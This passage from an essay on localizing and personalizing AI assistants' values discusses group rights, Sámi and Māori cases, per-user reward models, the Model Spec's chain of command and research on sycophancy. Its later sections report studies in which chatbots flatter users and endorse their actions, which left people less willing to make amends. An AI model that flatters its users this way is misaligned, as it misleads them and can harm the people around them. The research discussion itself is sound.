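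His most useful distinction for AI is between external protections, which shield a group from the majority's decisions, and internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members may do. He generally accepts the first and rejects the second. Te Hiku's refusal to give companies its recordings is an external protection. If a tribe configured an assistant not to tell women about their legal rights, that would be an internal restriction. In practice, the same rule can both shield a group and restrict its members.

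### Minorities within minorities

India applies different family laws to different religious communities. In 1975 a lawyer in Indore forced his wife, Shah Bano, out of their home after more than forty years of marriage. She later asked a court for maintenance, and he divorced her and argued that Muslim law required him to support her only for a waiting period of about three months. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled for her in the dispute over 179.20 rupees a month, because a general law against leaving wives destitute applied to husbands of every religion.

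Muslim organisations protested, and in 1986 the Indian parliament passed an act meant to limit a Muslim husband's support for his divorced wife to the waiting period and leave further support to her relatives and religious trusts. The men who defended this rule on the community's behalf had nothing to lose from it. Critics of group rights often cite the case because the government protected a minority from the majority at the expense of divorced Muslim women, a weaker group within that minority.

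Their distrust of the court was understandable, though. The judges had interpreted the Quran for Muslims and called for a common family law, which Hindu nationalists were also demanding. Later courts did much to restore the women's position without abolishing Muslim family law. In 2001 the Supreme Court read the act as requiring a husband to provide, within the waiting period, for his former wife's future, and in 2024 it confirmed that divorced Muslim women can also use the general law.

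Some liberals, such as Chandran Kukathas, think that a group may largely run its own affairs as long as its members are free to leave. That freedom would have been little use to Shah Bano, then in her sixties, who would have had to give up her religion, and perhaps her family, to get money for food. Ayelet Shachar argues in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) that nobody should have to choose between her culture and her rights. She proposes dividing authority within a single area of life, so that neither the group nor the state controls all of it. In family law, the community could decide who is validly married in its eyes, while the state decided property and support. If the community failed to help a member with a matter under its control, she could take that matter to the state and remain a member for everything else.

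Under this arrangement Shah Bano could have had a religious divorce and a state maintenance order. Divorce and maintenance can't always be fully separated, because a woman's right to support may depend on whether she is still married. Relatives may also shun someone who goes to a state court, even if the rules allow it. Still, Shachar's plan is much less demanding for a vulnerable member than leaving the community altogether, and leaders who know that members can go elsewhere have a reason to treat them better.

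### What an enrolled setting would need

Suppose the Sámi Parliament of Finland wrote a set of defaults for an AI assistant. They might cover Sámi place names, respectful terms, and how to explain a dispute over reindeer pasture. A company could apply them to the accounts of everyone on the parliament's electoral roll. Enrolment would be a better localization signal than an IP address, because each person on the roll had chosen to identify with the group and the group had accepted them.

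Such a setting would need a body with authority to write and change it. The Sámi Parliament has that authority for language and culture, though fewer than half of enrolled voters voted in 2019. It has no mandate to choose answers about abortion or NATO, on which Sámi disagree. Even on cultural questions, the few hundred speakers of Skolt Sámi might object if members who mostly speak Northern Sámi decided how an assistant tells their history. The parliament could let Skolt representatives write that part. For Māori customs, the equivalent body would often be a tribe.

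The electoral roll would be a poor basis for deciding who gets Sámi answers from an AI. It leaves out children, as well as Sámi who fail the criteria or prefer not to enrol. The Constitutional Law Committee was worried to learn that Finnish authorities had sometimes considered whether a person was on the roll when making other decisions. It insisted that enrolment should have no legal significance beyond the election. An AI company that relied on the roll would be making the same mistake as those authorities.

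The parliament needs a register to decide who may elect the people who write the setting, but nobody needs to check a register before letting someone use the setting. The company could offer "defaults by the Sámi Parliament" to anyone, and a Finnish teacher in Rovaniemi who chose them would do no harm. In Miller's terms, the roll would define the constituency, and users would choose whether to join the domain.

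A user must also be able to opt out without asking or telling the parliament. Following Shachar, she should be able to opt out of one part at a time, for example by keeping the place names but asking for a different account of the pasture dispute. Some information should be available whatever the setting. If she asks how to leave a violent husband, the assistant should give her the law and the number of a shelter, even if the defaults recommend talking to an elder first. A parent might choose the setting for a child, but the child should still be able to get the same information.

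### The danger of a list

People who want to harm a minority can use a list of its members. The Dutch population register recorded religion before the Second World War, and during the occupation it helped the Germans and Dutch officials find Jews, though its creators had not intended this. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, a much larger share than in Belgium or France. Historians cite the thorough register as one of several reasons for the difference.

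Finland's safeguards for the Sámi roll address this danger. Anyone may read the roll for ten weekdays in each election cycle, but nobody may copy or photograph it. At other times it is secret, except for a few purposes connected with the parliament's work. A voter can have her name left off, and the electoral board can add a voter's adult child only after the child states in writing that she considers herself Sámi.

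An AI company would find it hard to match these rules. If it labelled accounts as Sámi, the labels would probably end up in backups, usage statistics and conversation records. A hacker could copy thousands of them in seconds, and a government could demand them. EU law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin, but the law could change while the list still exists. Each label would also be linked to everything the person had asked the assistant, which reveals far more than an electoral roll does.

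A setting that anyone can choose reduces the risk because choosing it doesn't prove that the user is Sámi. But if few non-Sámi users chose it, the choice would still be a good clue. The company could store the choice on the user's device and send the model only the defaults relevant to a question, without the name of the group that wrote them. Even then, a request for Skolt place names would be some evidence that the user is Sámi.

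Some knowledge, such as the location of a sacred site, may be meant for members only, and a setting open to everyone can't protect it. The parliament could issue members a digital pass that proves membership without revealing a name, but the company would still learn that whoever used the pass was Sámi. It may be safer to keep such knowledge out of the assistant and let members ask someone they know.

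## How an assistant is fitted to one person's values

Personalization makes a single user the unit of localization, whereas everyone who chose defaults written by the Sámi Parliament would get the same ones. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Preference personalization changes how the assistant communicates, such as how long or formal its answers are. Knowledge personalization lets it remember facts about the user. Value personalization adapts it to her ideology or moral outlook. Only this last kind would replace her country's or culture's values with her own.

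A developer can let the user write instructions, have software store what she says, or train a model to predict which answers she would prefer. Each method can capture more about her than the one before it, but she will find it harder to inspect and correct.

### Stated instructions

ChatGPT's settings let users choose a style and tone and adjust warmth and emoji separately, according to OpenAI's release notes. Users can also write instructions in their own words, which OpenAI adds to each conversation so that the model receives them along with the question. Users can see exactly what they asked for and change it at any time.

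The best evidence of what instructions people would write for an AI model comes from PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and others published in 2024. It links a survey of 1,500 people to their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, in which they rated the answers. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave.

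*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, with 49% of respondents asking for it, and no other value reached 25%. But respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted the consensus of experts, and a few wanted facts that they thought political correctness was hiding. Two users could therefore both write "always tell me the truth" and want opposite answers about vaccines. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

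Other requests conflict. About 15% of respondents commented on whether the model should seem human, and of these, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse or add warnings, had more supporters than opponents, but some respondents called them censorship. A single model can't satisfy both sides, which is the main argument for personalization.

The average answer was only 40 words long, so the percentages show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness probably still wanted it. People who fill in a settings page will probably write just as briefly, so it would also be unclear whether they want the values they leave out. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, and the respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from poorer countries.

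Prompting users to explain what they mean can reduce the ambiguity. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), 21 people taught a simulated farm worker to be "respectful". The worker picked apples and collected rubbish on a grid of four orchards, one of which it owned. Each person watched a few varied examples and explained whether the worker had behaved respectfully. A language model then generated possible reasons for the person's judgements, such as that respect meant staying out of other people's orchards, and suggested something they might have overlooked, such as whether the worker helped to clear rubbish. Finally, the person answered questions about the cases where the system's predictions were least certain. The participants' definitions of respect varied widely, and the system predicted their judgements better than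 simpler methods did. However, few people would go through such an interview for every value they hold.

### Memory

An assistant with memory can pick up preferences without an interview. Typically, software saves short notes from a conversation, searches them when the user asks something new, and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, note that people reveal preferences only occasionally in long conversations, which makes the relevant ones hard to retrieve.

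A saved note can also be too general. Suppose a man asks for blunt criticism of his job application, and the software saves "prefers blunt answers". A month later he writes that his mother has died. The note correctly records what he wanted for the application, but it is useless or even harmful as a guide to answering him now. Guan and colleagues give a milder example, of someone who wants professional answers to technical questions and empathetic ones in casual conversation. They add that most existing methods treat a person's preferences as constant.

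### A reward model with weights for each user

The most thorough method uses a *reward model*, a program that scores possible answers by how much people would like them. In ordinary training, people choose between pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. One reward model usually stands for everybody. A personalized version gives each user her own weights:

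r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here u is the user, x is her question and y is a possible answer. φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describe the answer, such as how frank and how technical it is, and these are the same for every user. The list w_u has one weight for each quality, showing how much this user cares about it, with a negative weight for a quality she dislikes. The dot means multiplying each quality's number by its weight and adding up the results. The total, r_u(x, y), is the answer's score for this user.

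Suppose ten people ask whether they should turn down a job in another city because their parents want them nearby. A candid answer is that the job looks better for them and they are free to take it. A deferential answer starts with the parents' needs and suggests getting their agreement first. If the two numbers in φ measure candour and deference, the candid answer is (1, 0) and the deferential one is (0, 1). Six of the people want candour, so their weights are (1, 0). The other four want deference, so their weights are (0, 1).

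A pooled model that counts everyone equally averages the ten users' weights, which gives (0.6, 0.4). The candid answer scores 0.6 and the deferential one 0.4, so the model gives all ten users the candid answer, which satisfies only six. If the model instead chose at random, giving the candid answer 60% of the time, it would satisfy only 5.2 users on average. A personal model uses each user's own weights and satisfies all ten.

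The pooled result depends on how many people hold each preference and how strongly they feel. If the four cared twice as much, with weights of (0, 2), the averages would be 0.6 and 0.8, and everyone would get the deferential answer. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, a choice between two answers doesn't show how strong a preference is, so a developer may not know which case applies.

The data used to fit a model to people's values has often come from hired workers rather than users. Kirk and colleagues cite early work at OpenAI, where five contractors supplied half of the data, and at Anthropic, where roughly 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this implicit personalisation because the supposedly general model is already fitted to a few people.

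The personal model satisfies all ten users only if it predicts every user's preference correctly. If it predicts each preference correctly with probability p, it satisfies 10p users on average, so it beats the pooled model only when p is above 0.6. This threshold rises as more users agree. If nine of the ten wanted candour, the personal model would have to be right more than 90% of the time to beat the pooled model.

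### Predicting one person's answers

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) measured how well models make this kind of guess. They turned the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I feel very secure these days". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 of the person's statements and then predicted the person's answers to questions it hadn't seen.

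The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The broad version of the test merged similar options, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", while the exact version kept them separate.

| Method of prediction | Broad answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, told only the person's demographics | 60.3 | 40.7 |
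| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |

Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did worse than a rule that gave everyone the world's most common answer. None of the ten models tested beat that rule on broad answers, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close with 64.7%. For these models, p from the earlier example was below the break-even point, so a developer who used them to personalize answers would have satisfied fewer people than by giving everyone the same answer.

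The statements did contain useful information. A simple method that found the respondents with the most similar answers and took their most common response reached 73.7%, and a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the survey did about as well. The general-purpose models therefore used the information poorly. The best method also relied on a group, but it grouped people by the similarity of their answers, regardless of where they live.

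A person's other answers help more on some subjects than on others. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religious questions from 37% to 73%, presumably because someone who prays every day will probably answer other questions about God in a predictable way. Accuracy on economic questions stayed at 58%.

Later studies gave models more information about each person. For "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (November 2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model correctly predicted about 69% of their answers to a long-running American survey. The participants repeated only about 81% of their own answers two weeks later, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were. This inconsistency suggests that no system could come near 100%, because people change their minds or answer carelessly.

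*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, reported less encouraging results. The study built models of individual Americans from long questionnaires and compared each model's answers with its human counterpart's in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. The two findings are compatible, because a model can often be right without distinguishing between people. If 80% of people give the same answer, a model that always gives that answer will be right 80% of the time without using any information about the individual. Personalization depends on the differences between people, which correlation measures more directly than accuracy does.

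### Choices between answers that are too alike

A personal reward model can learn a user's weights only from differences in φ between the answers she chooses among. If both answers are equally secular, her choice gives no evidence of how much religion matters to her.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who write, "I'm struggling with a loss". One would find comfort in an answer that mentions her faith, and the other would prefer a secular answer. If every answer on offer is secular, the religious user still has to choose one, and her choice will look like a preference for secular answers.

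To find out how often this happens, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. One answer was a language model's ordinary reply, and the researchers had picked the other three from model-generated text. For most requests, two of those three were at opposite ends of one of the two scales on Inglehart and Welzel's map, and the third was balanced. People differed widely within every country, with substantial numbers in all four corners of the map.

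The models differed much less. Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to 21 of them, and almost all of their English answers were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same request, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no traditional answer, or none that put economic and physical security first. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help. The exact figures are uncertain because the answers were classified by another AI model, which had agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, but the pattern is too strong to be explained by labelling errors.

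When the researchers told a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% on average. Four standard training methods learned people's preferences better from one model's varied answers than from the ordinary answers of 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Many participants compared answers in several conversations, so a developer can estimate one person's weights from these repeated choices.

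### Starting from a group average

A reward model has no information about a new user's weights. Engineers call this the *cold start* problem, and a survey by Guan and colleagues lists it among the main challenges of personalization. The obvious starting point is the average for similar people. The survey includes age, gender and education among the signals a system can use to infer preferences.

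Statisticians have a standard way to combine a group's average with a person's own record:

estimate = (n × her own average + k × the group's average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of choices she has made so far, and k is the number of choices the group's average counts as. Suppose a system rates users' taste for candour from 0 to 1 and gives candid answers to anyone above 0.5. The Kurdish speaker in Berlin has an account that is still listed as Turkish. Suppose also that users with Turkish accounts average 0.3, her own choices average 0.9, and k is 10. Before she has chosen anything, the estimate is 0.3 and she gets deferential answers. After six choices it is 0.525, and the answers become candid. After 40 it is 0.78.

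Most people just want a reply, so she will probably never compare answers, and the system will keep treating her as an average user with a Turkish account. Kirk and colleagues list the effort of comparing answers among the drawbacks of personalization and call it a kind of volunteer labour. A user who doesn't make that effort gets a group's values presented as her own, and she is less likely to object than if the setting were labelled "Turkey".

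An accurate group average is still better than nothing. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did almost as well with demographic facts alone (60.3%) as with 50 of the person's own statements (60.6%). But new users don't normally supply a full demographic profile, which in this test included up to 31 facts, such as whether the person was an immigrant. A company that knows only a user's country knows much less about their values, since most differences in values lie within countries.

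### Names as cultural cues

A name is often the first information an assistant receives about a person. She may enter it when she signs up, or it may appear in a letter she wants help with. In *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), Siddhesh Pawar, Arnav Arora and colleagues added names to ordinary requests for suggestions and checked the answers for assumptions about the user's culture. They found strong assumptions for names from several cultures. A model might suggest Japanese dishes to someone with a Japanese name who asks what to cook for a guest, even if she has never been to Japan.

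OpenAI's October 2024 study of names in ChatGPT had more reassuring results. It found no difference in the overall quality of answers for names associated with different genders and ethnic groups. When the name did change an answer, fewer than 1% of the changes reflected a harmful stereotype. But an answer can be wrong for a user without containing a harmful stereotype. For example, ChatGPT might advise a woman with a Turkish name to talk to her parents before taking a job. Few people would call that advice harmful, but she might have wanted the frank opinion that other users get.

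Names are also an unreliable guide to descent. Turkish registry offices long refused many Kurdish names, so a Kurdish family may have registered their daughter under a Turkish one. A system that infers her culture from that name would be relying on the result of state policy towards Kurds. Names also mislead about people who took a spouse's surname or were named by adoptive parents.

The result may also depend on where the cue appears. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares six ways of conveying the same background to a model, including names and records of earlier conversations, and finds that the results differ. It treats the conversations as the most realistic cue, because every user has left some after the first message. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) concludes that a test using only names can't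 establish how a model treats a group in general. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) similarly reports that, for relationship advice, telling a model about a person's background isn't equivalent to having it write in her language.

For the question about the job, an assistant could ask, "Do you want my frank view, or help in talking to your parents?" instead of guessing. If all ten users in the earlier example answered, the assistant would satisfy all of them without knowing anyone's name or nationality. It can't ask about every quality of every answer, but it could ask only when people's preferences differ and the choice matters.

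### Three tiers and the chain of command

An assistant shouldn't act on some preferences even if it has identified them correctly. Under the three tiers that Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023, the state's restrictions come first, then the provider's, and the user can adjust only what remains.

For example, Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, so a first-tier rule there could stop an assistant from writing leaflets that deny the Holocaust, whatever the user's settings. American law generally permits such leaflets, so only the provider's rule would stop the assistant there. A user in either country could still ask for shorter answers or for advice that takes her religion into account.

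OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a similar way and calls this ranking the *chain of command*. The October 2025 version lists five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. The model gathers all instructions that might apply and drops any that conflict with a higher level. If two instructions at the same level conflict, it follows the later one.

| Who sets the rule | Kirk and colleagues' proposal | Model Spec |
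|---|---|---|
| A state or supranational body | First tier | No level of its own |
| The AI company | Second tier | Root and system levels |
| A business that builds on the model | No separate tier | Developer level |
| The user | Third tier | User level |

Kirk and colleagues' proposal differs most from the Model Spec in who sets the rules that nobody can change. Public authorities set them in the proposal, while only OpenAI sets them in the Model Spec. Law still matters under the Model Spec because the root rules, which OpenAI writes, require the model to avoid helping to break it.

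The developer level also has no counterpart in the three tiers. If a company builds a homework assistant on OpenAI's model and tells it not to discuss politics, a pupil can't undo this in her settings. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. This is plausible for an app that people choose themselves, but a pupil usually can't choose her school's software.

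Within these limits, a user has considerable freedom to choose the assistant's viewpoint. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule to take an objective point of view as a user-level default, so a user can replace it with an explicit request. The woman in Berlin could ask for the strongest case for Kurdish-language schools, or for an adviser who argues as a Turkish nationalist would. She couldn't get help threatening a headteacher who refused to offer Kurdish, because a root rule forbids helping people to harm others. Nor could she override a system-level rule, such as one that OpenAI applies to users of a certain age.

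The Spec also distinguishes what a user asks for from what the model infers about her. Inferences from "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" can override a guideline but not a user-level default. If a saved note records that she likes informal answers, the model may drop its formal tone, but it shouldn't abandon an objective point of view because her name or past questions suggest which side she is on. The Spec lets her choose a viewpoint, yet it also holds that personalization, like localization, should never override anything above a guideline. The best way to reconcile these rules seems to be that she can change a default by asking, but the company can't change it for her based on inferences.

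That line is hard to draw for the question about the job. If OpenAI treats the choice between the candid and the deferential answer as a matter of tone, the model could infer which to give from the user's name. But the two answers give different advice about whether to obey one's parents, and a user who got the deferential one wouldn't know there had been a choice. If the difference counts as a viewpoint, the model should give her an answer that weighs both considerations fairly until she says which she prefers.

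## Whether personal settings can replace collective decisions

People make some decisions together for reasons that have nothing to do with how well anyone can predict their wishes. Those reasons would remain even if a company's assistant always knew whether a user wanted candour or deference about a job, and every user could have an assistant with her own values. The company would no longer need country, language or culture as a rough guide to what a user wants, but a parliament or a tribe could still have decisions to make.

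### The case for letting each person decide

Personal settings avoid the boundary problem, which arises only when one answer has to serve a whole group. The woman in Berlin can choose how her assistant discusses Kurdish-language schools without anyone deciding whether she belongs with Germans, Turks or Kurds.

Personal settings also protect people whom the group would outvote. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a discriminatory policy wouldn't become just because a population strongly supported it. With his own settings, the gay man in Amman wouldn't have to wait for most Jordanians to change their minds.

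*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for the individual user as the unit of localization. A shared model follows the majority, so someone who is in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for her in all three ways. A personal model would serve her better, and nobody in the majority would lose anything.

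Gârbacea adds that no way of combining preferences is neutral, and cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a few reasonable-sounding conditions at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to training chatbots. It is also a weak argument against collective decisions in general, because parliaments face the same problem and still pass laws that the losing side accepts.

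John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so society will often be wrong when it interferes in her private affairs. A woman who wants marriage advice that takes her faith seriously shouldn't need other people's approval to get it from an AI assistant. Mill limited his argument to adults and to conduct that doesn't harm others, and both limits matter for AI assistants.

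### Who sets the options

A user who picks her own settings still starts from the AI company's defaults, and most people leave defaults alone. In "The Power of Suggestion" (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose from about half to more than 80%, although everyone had been free to join before. An assistant's default moral outlook may be just as persistent, since many users won't know it has one.

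Some values are also harder for a model to adapt to than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that a model adapted more readily to users who put other people's welfare first than to users who put their own success first. Its methods improved the match for both groups but didn't close the gap. A user who puts her own success first might therefore describe her values accurately and still get advice better suited to someone who puts others first.

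Defenders of personal settings can reply that every provider decides what to offer, just as a shop decides what to stock. A user who writes her own instructions has far more choice than a menu would give her, and she can switch to a competitor if she dislikes the result. This is a good answer about the range of options, but it is less convincing about defaults. She can't reject a default she hasn't noticed, and a competitor's may be much the same, judging by the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues compared.

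Personal settings don't cover the rules that no user can change. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. The bounds would come from "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree. So even this proposal to personalize assistants depends on a collective decision about what to exempt from personalization.

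### Ten users with flattering assistants

Some AI answers affect people other than the user. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others, and *socially aligned* if it takes account of everyone affected. If every user's system is directly aligned, every user can end up worse off.

The ten know one another, and each can choose a balanced assistant or a flattering one. The flattering assistant tells its owner that she was right to quarrel with her colleague. She enjoys this and gains 1, but she also becomes a slightly worse colleague and friend, which costs each of the other nine 0.3. If k people choose flattery, the results are:

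each owner of a flattering assistant: 1 − 0.3 × (k − 1)

everyone else: −0.3 × k

| People with a flattering assistant | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| 10 | −1.7 | – | −17 |

A person who switches to a flattering assistant is better off by 1, whatever the others do. All ten therefore switch, and each ends up with −1.7 instead of the 0 she would have had if nobody had switched, even though none of them was mistaken about what she wanted. Anyone who switches back to the balanced assistant alone falls further, from −1.7 to −2.7. All ten would gain from a common rule against flattery, so they would all have reason to vote for it.

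But this depends on how much each of the other nine loses. Their combined loss exceeds the owner's gain only if each loses more than one-ninth, or about 0.11. If each lost 0.1 per assistant, ten flattering assistants would leave everyone with a net gain of 0.1, and a ban would make them all worse off.

A liberal could also object to counting every negative effect. If an assistant helps a woman become more devout and this irritates her colleagues, their irritation is no reason for a rule, however great it is. The 0.3 counts only if it represents something she owes them, such as an apology or a fair hearing.

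### What experiments on flattery have found

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot left people about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

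This matches the example, in which the user benefits and someone else is probably worse off. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and didn't ask the other person in the conflict whether they ever received an apology.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who did so with a neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people put more blame on the other person in a conflict or consider that person's perspective less. The harm in this study therefore fell mainly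 on the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If the ten people in the example split in about the same way, the four or five who chose otherwise would do worst. They would be harmed by the flattery the others received without enjoying any themselves, and their own settings couldn't protect them from this.

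The best evidence against the example comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest, how much money to give a stranger and how much to pay into a common fund. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the way the person was already leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The chatbot seems to have given people enough useful information to outweigh the flattery.

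A more sycophantic version brought people together less than the ordinary version did, but it didn't drive them apart compared with having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyable. This is consistent with the finding that most people choose sycophancy, since the ordinary version was already sycophantic and may have flattered them as much as they liked.

The studies differ mainly in what they compare. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a better one, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared it with no chatbot. A sycophantic assistant can be worse than a balanced one and still better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's result also shows only that choices moved closer together, which could happen whether people became more or less generous. None of the three studies measured the harm to other people, which is set at 0.3 in the example. Researchers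 could measure this by giving one of two flatmates a sycophantic assistant and asking the other a month later how things were going. The evidence so far justifies asking companies for a balanced default, but not a law against flattery.

### Consumers and citizens

All ten people in the example choose flattery but would vote against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Republic.com* (2001) that such splits are common, because people want different things as consumers and as citizens. Someone may watch mostly sitcoms and still support public money for serious broadcasting. Her choices are consistent, because what to watch tonight and what kind of television a country should have are different questions.

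The philosopher Mark Sagoff described a similar split among his students in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). Many said they would visit a ski resort that Disney had planned for a wild valley in California, but thought it would be wrong to build it. A woman might likewise choose a flattering assistant after a bad day at work and still want a rule against assistants simply telling teenagers what they want to hear. A company that looked only at her choices would not learn that she wants this rule.

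A user can act on some of her wishes about AI without a law. Gârbacea notes that many people would prefer not to be caught in a filter bubble, where they meet only views they already hold, and that an assistant could learn this preference along with the others. A user can also simply tell her assistant to argue with her. But personal settings work only for wishes about herself, because they don't change what other assistants tell her neighbours' children.

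A second reply is that it is easy to support a high-minded rule that other people have to live with. A majority might vote for assistants that recommend patriotism or chastity and then ignore the advice. Sunstein's distinction shows that a person's choices as a consumer are incomplete evidence of what she wants, but not that her wishes as a citizen should always prevail. The case for a rule is stronger when it protects someone than when it only expresses the voters' ideals.

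### Information that people have in common

In *Republic.com*, Sunstein worried mainly about news that each reader had filtered to suit herself. He thought people who govern themselves need some shared experiences and some encounters with views they didn't choose. An AI assistant could separate people further than a news feed does, because it also explains what the news means.

Suppose a town is voting on whether to close a street to cars. A shopkeeper's AI assistant tells him how much trade similar streets have lost, and a parent's tells her how much cleaner the air became. Both answers are accurate. But when the two meet at the town hall, neither has heard the other's main point, and each may think the other is being unreasonable. A rule against altering facts for different users wouldn't prevent this, because the assistants only selected different facts.

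People have never all had the same information, since they have always read different newspapers or none. Giving everyone the same assistant also has dangers. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. If everyone in a town read the same cautious summary, they might have less to argue about, but they wouldn't necessarily make better decisions.

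These are good reasons not to give everyone an identical answer, but an assistant could still be required to mention the main considerations on each side before a vote, whoever asks. It could start with trade when answering the shopkeeper and with air quality when answering the parent.

### Diet, contraception and voting

A defender of personal settings can accept much of this and reply that self-government was never meant to cover everything. Democracies leave religion, friendship and reading largely to individuals, and many of their constitutions say so. A democracy can therefore decide collectively to leave a matter to personal settings, and the dispute is over which matters to leave.

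Gârbacea sorts personal settings by their effects on others. Users may freely set style, tone and level of detail. Personalization on moral questions, or for vulnerable users, needs safeguards such as openness about what the system is doing. Factual accuracy, safety information and protection from harm to third parties stay the same for everyone. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly holds that some high-stakes matters require people to agree on a common answer.

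This division gives the user full control over tone, but flattery is partly a matter of tone and may harm others. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to people's willingness to make amends, but endorsing their behaviour did. These results suggest that users could choose how friendly their assistant is, as long as it doesn't tell them they were right when they weren't.

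Religious dietary advice is the easiest case for personal settings. Many Sephardi Jews eat rice at Passover, while Ashkenazi Jews traditionally don't. If a woman's assistant follows her family's custom, her neighbours lose nothing, and no parliament should choose for her. She should name the custom herself rather than have the software infer it from her surname. Only a few facts in the answer have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a product contains wheat or what a diabetic risks by fasting.

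Personal settings can't determine how an assistant should answer a fifteen-year-old who asks for contraception advice, because the dispute is about whose settings count. She may want plain information, while her parents, who pay for the account, may want the assistant to send her to them. Somebody has to decide when a girl is mature enough to choose for herself, and societies have decided this differently. In England, a 1985 House of Lords ruling allows a doctor to prescribe contraception to a girl under sixteen without telling her parents if she understands what it involves. Texas generally requires a parent's consent.

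These laws determine what a doctor may do, but they don't show that an assistant should keep a girl in Texas from learning how contraception works or that emergency contraception works only within a few days after sex. This is safety information, and she should get it whatever settings her parents have chosen. Her family's beliefs could properly affect the rest of the conversation if she wants to talk about them.

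When someone asks how to vote, the choice is hers, but everyone has to live under the government that results. The Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, handles this well by showing everyone the same statements and personalizing only the result. Users say whether they agree with a few dozen political statements, and the tool shows how closely each party's answers match theirs. In May 2019 a court in Cologne stopped the tool because users could compare themselves with no more than eight parties at once, which put small parties at a disadvantage. It was back online within days, after the agency settled with the party that had sued.

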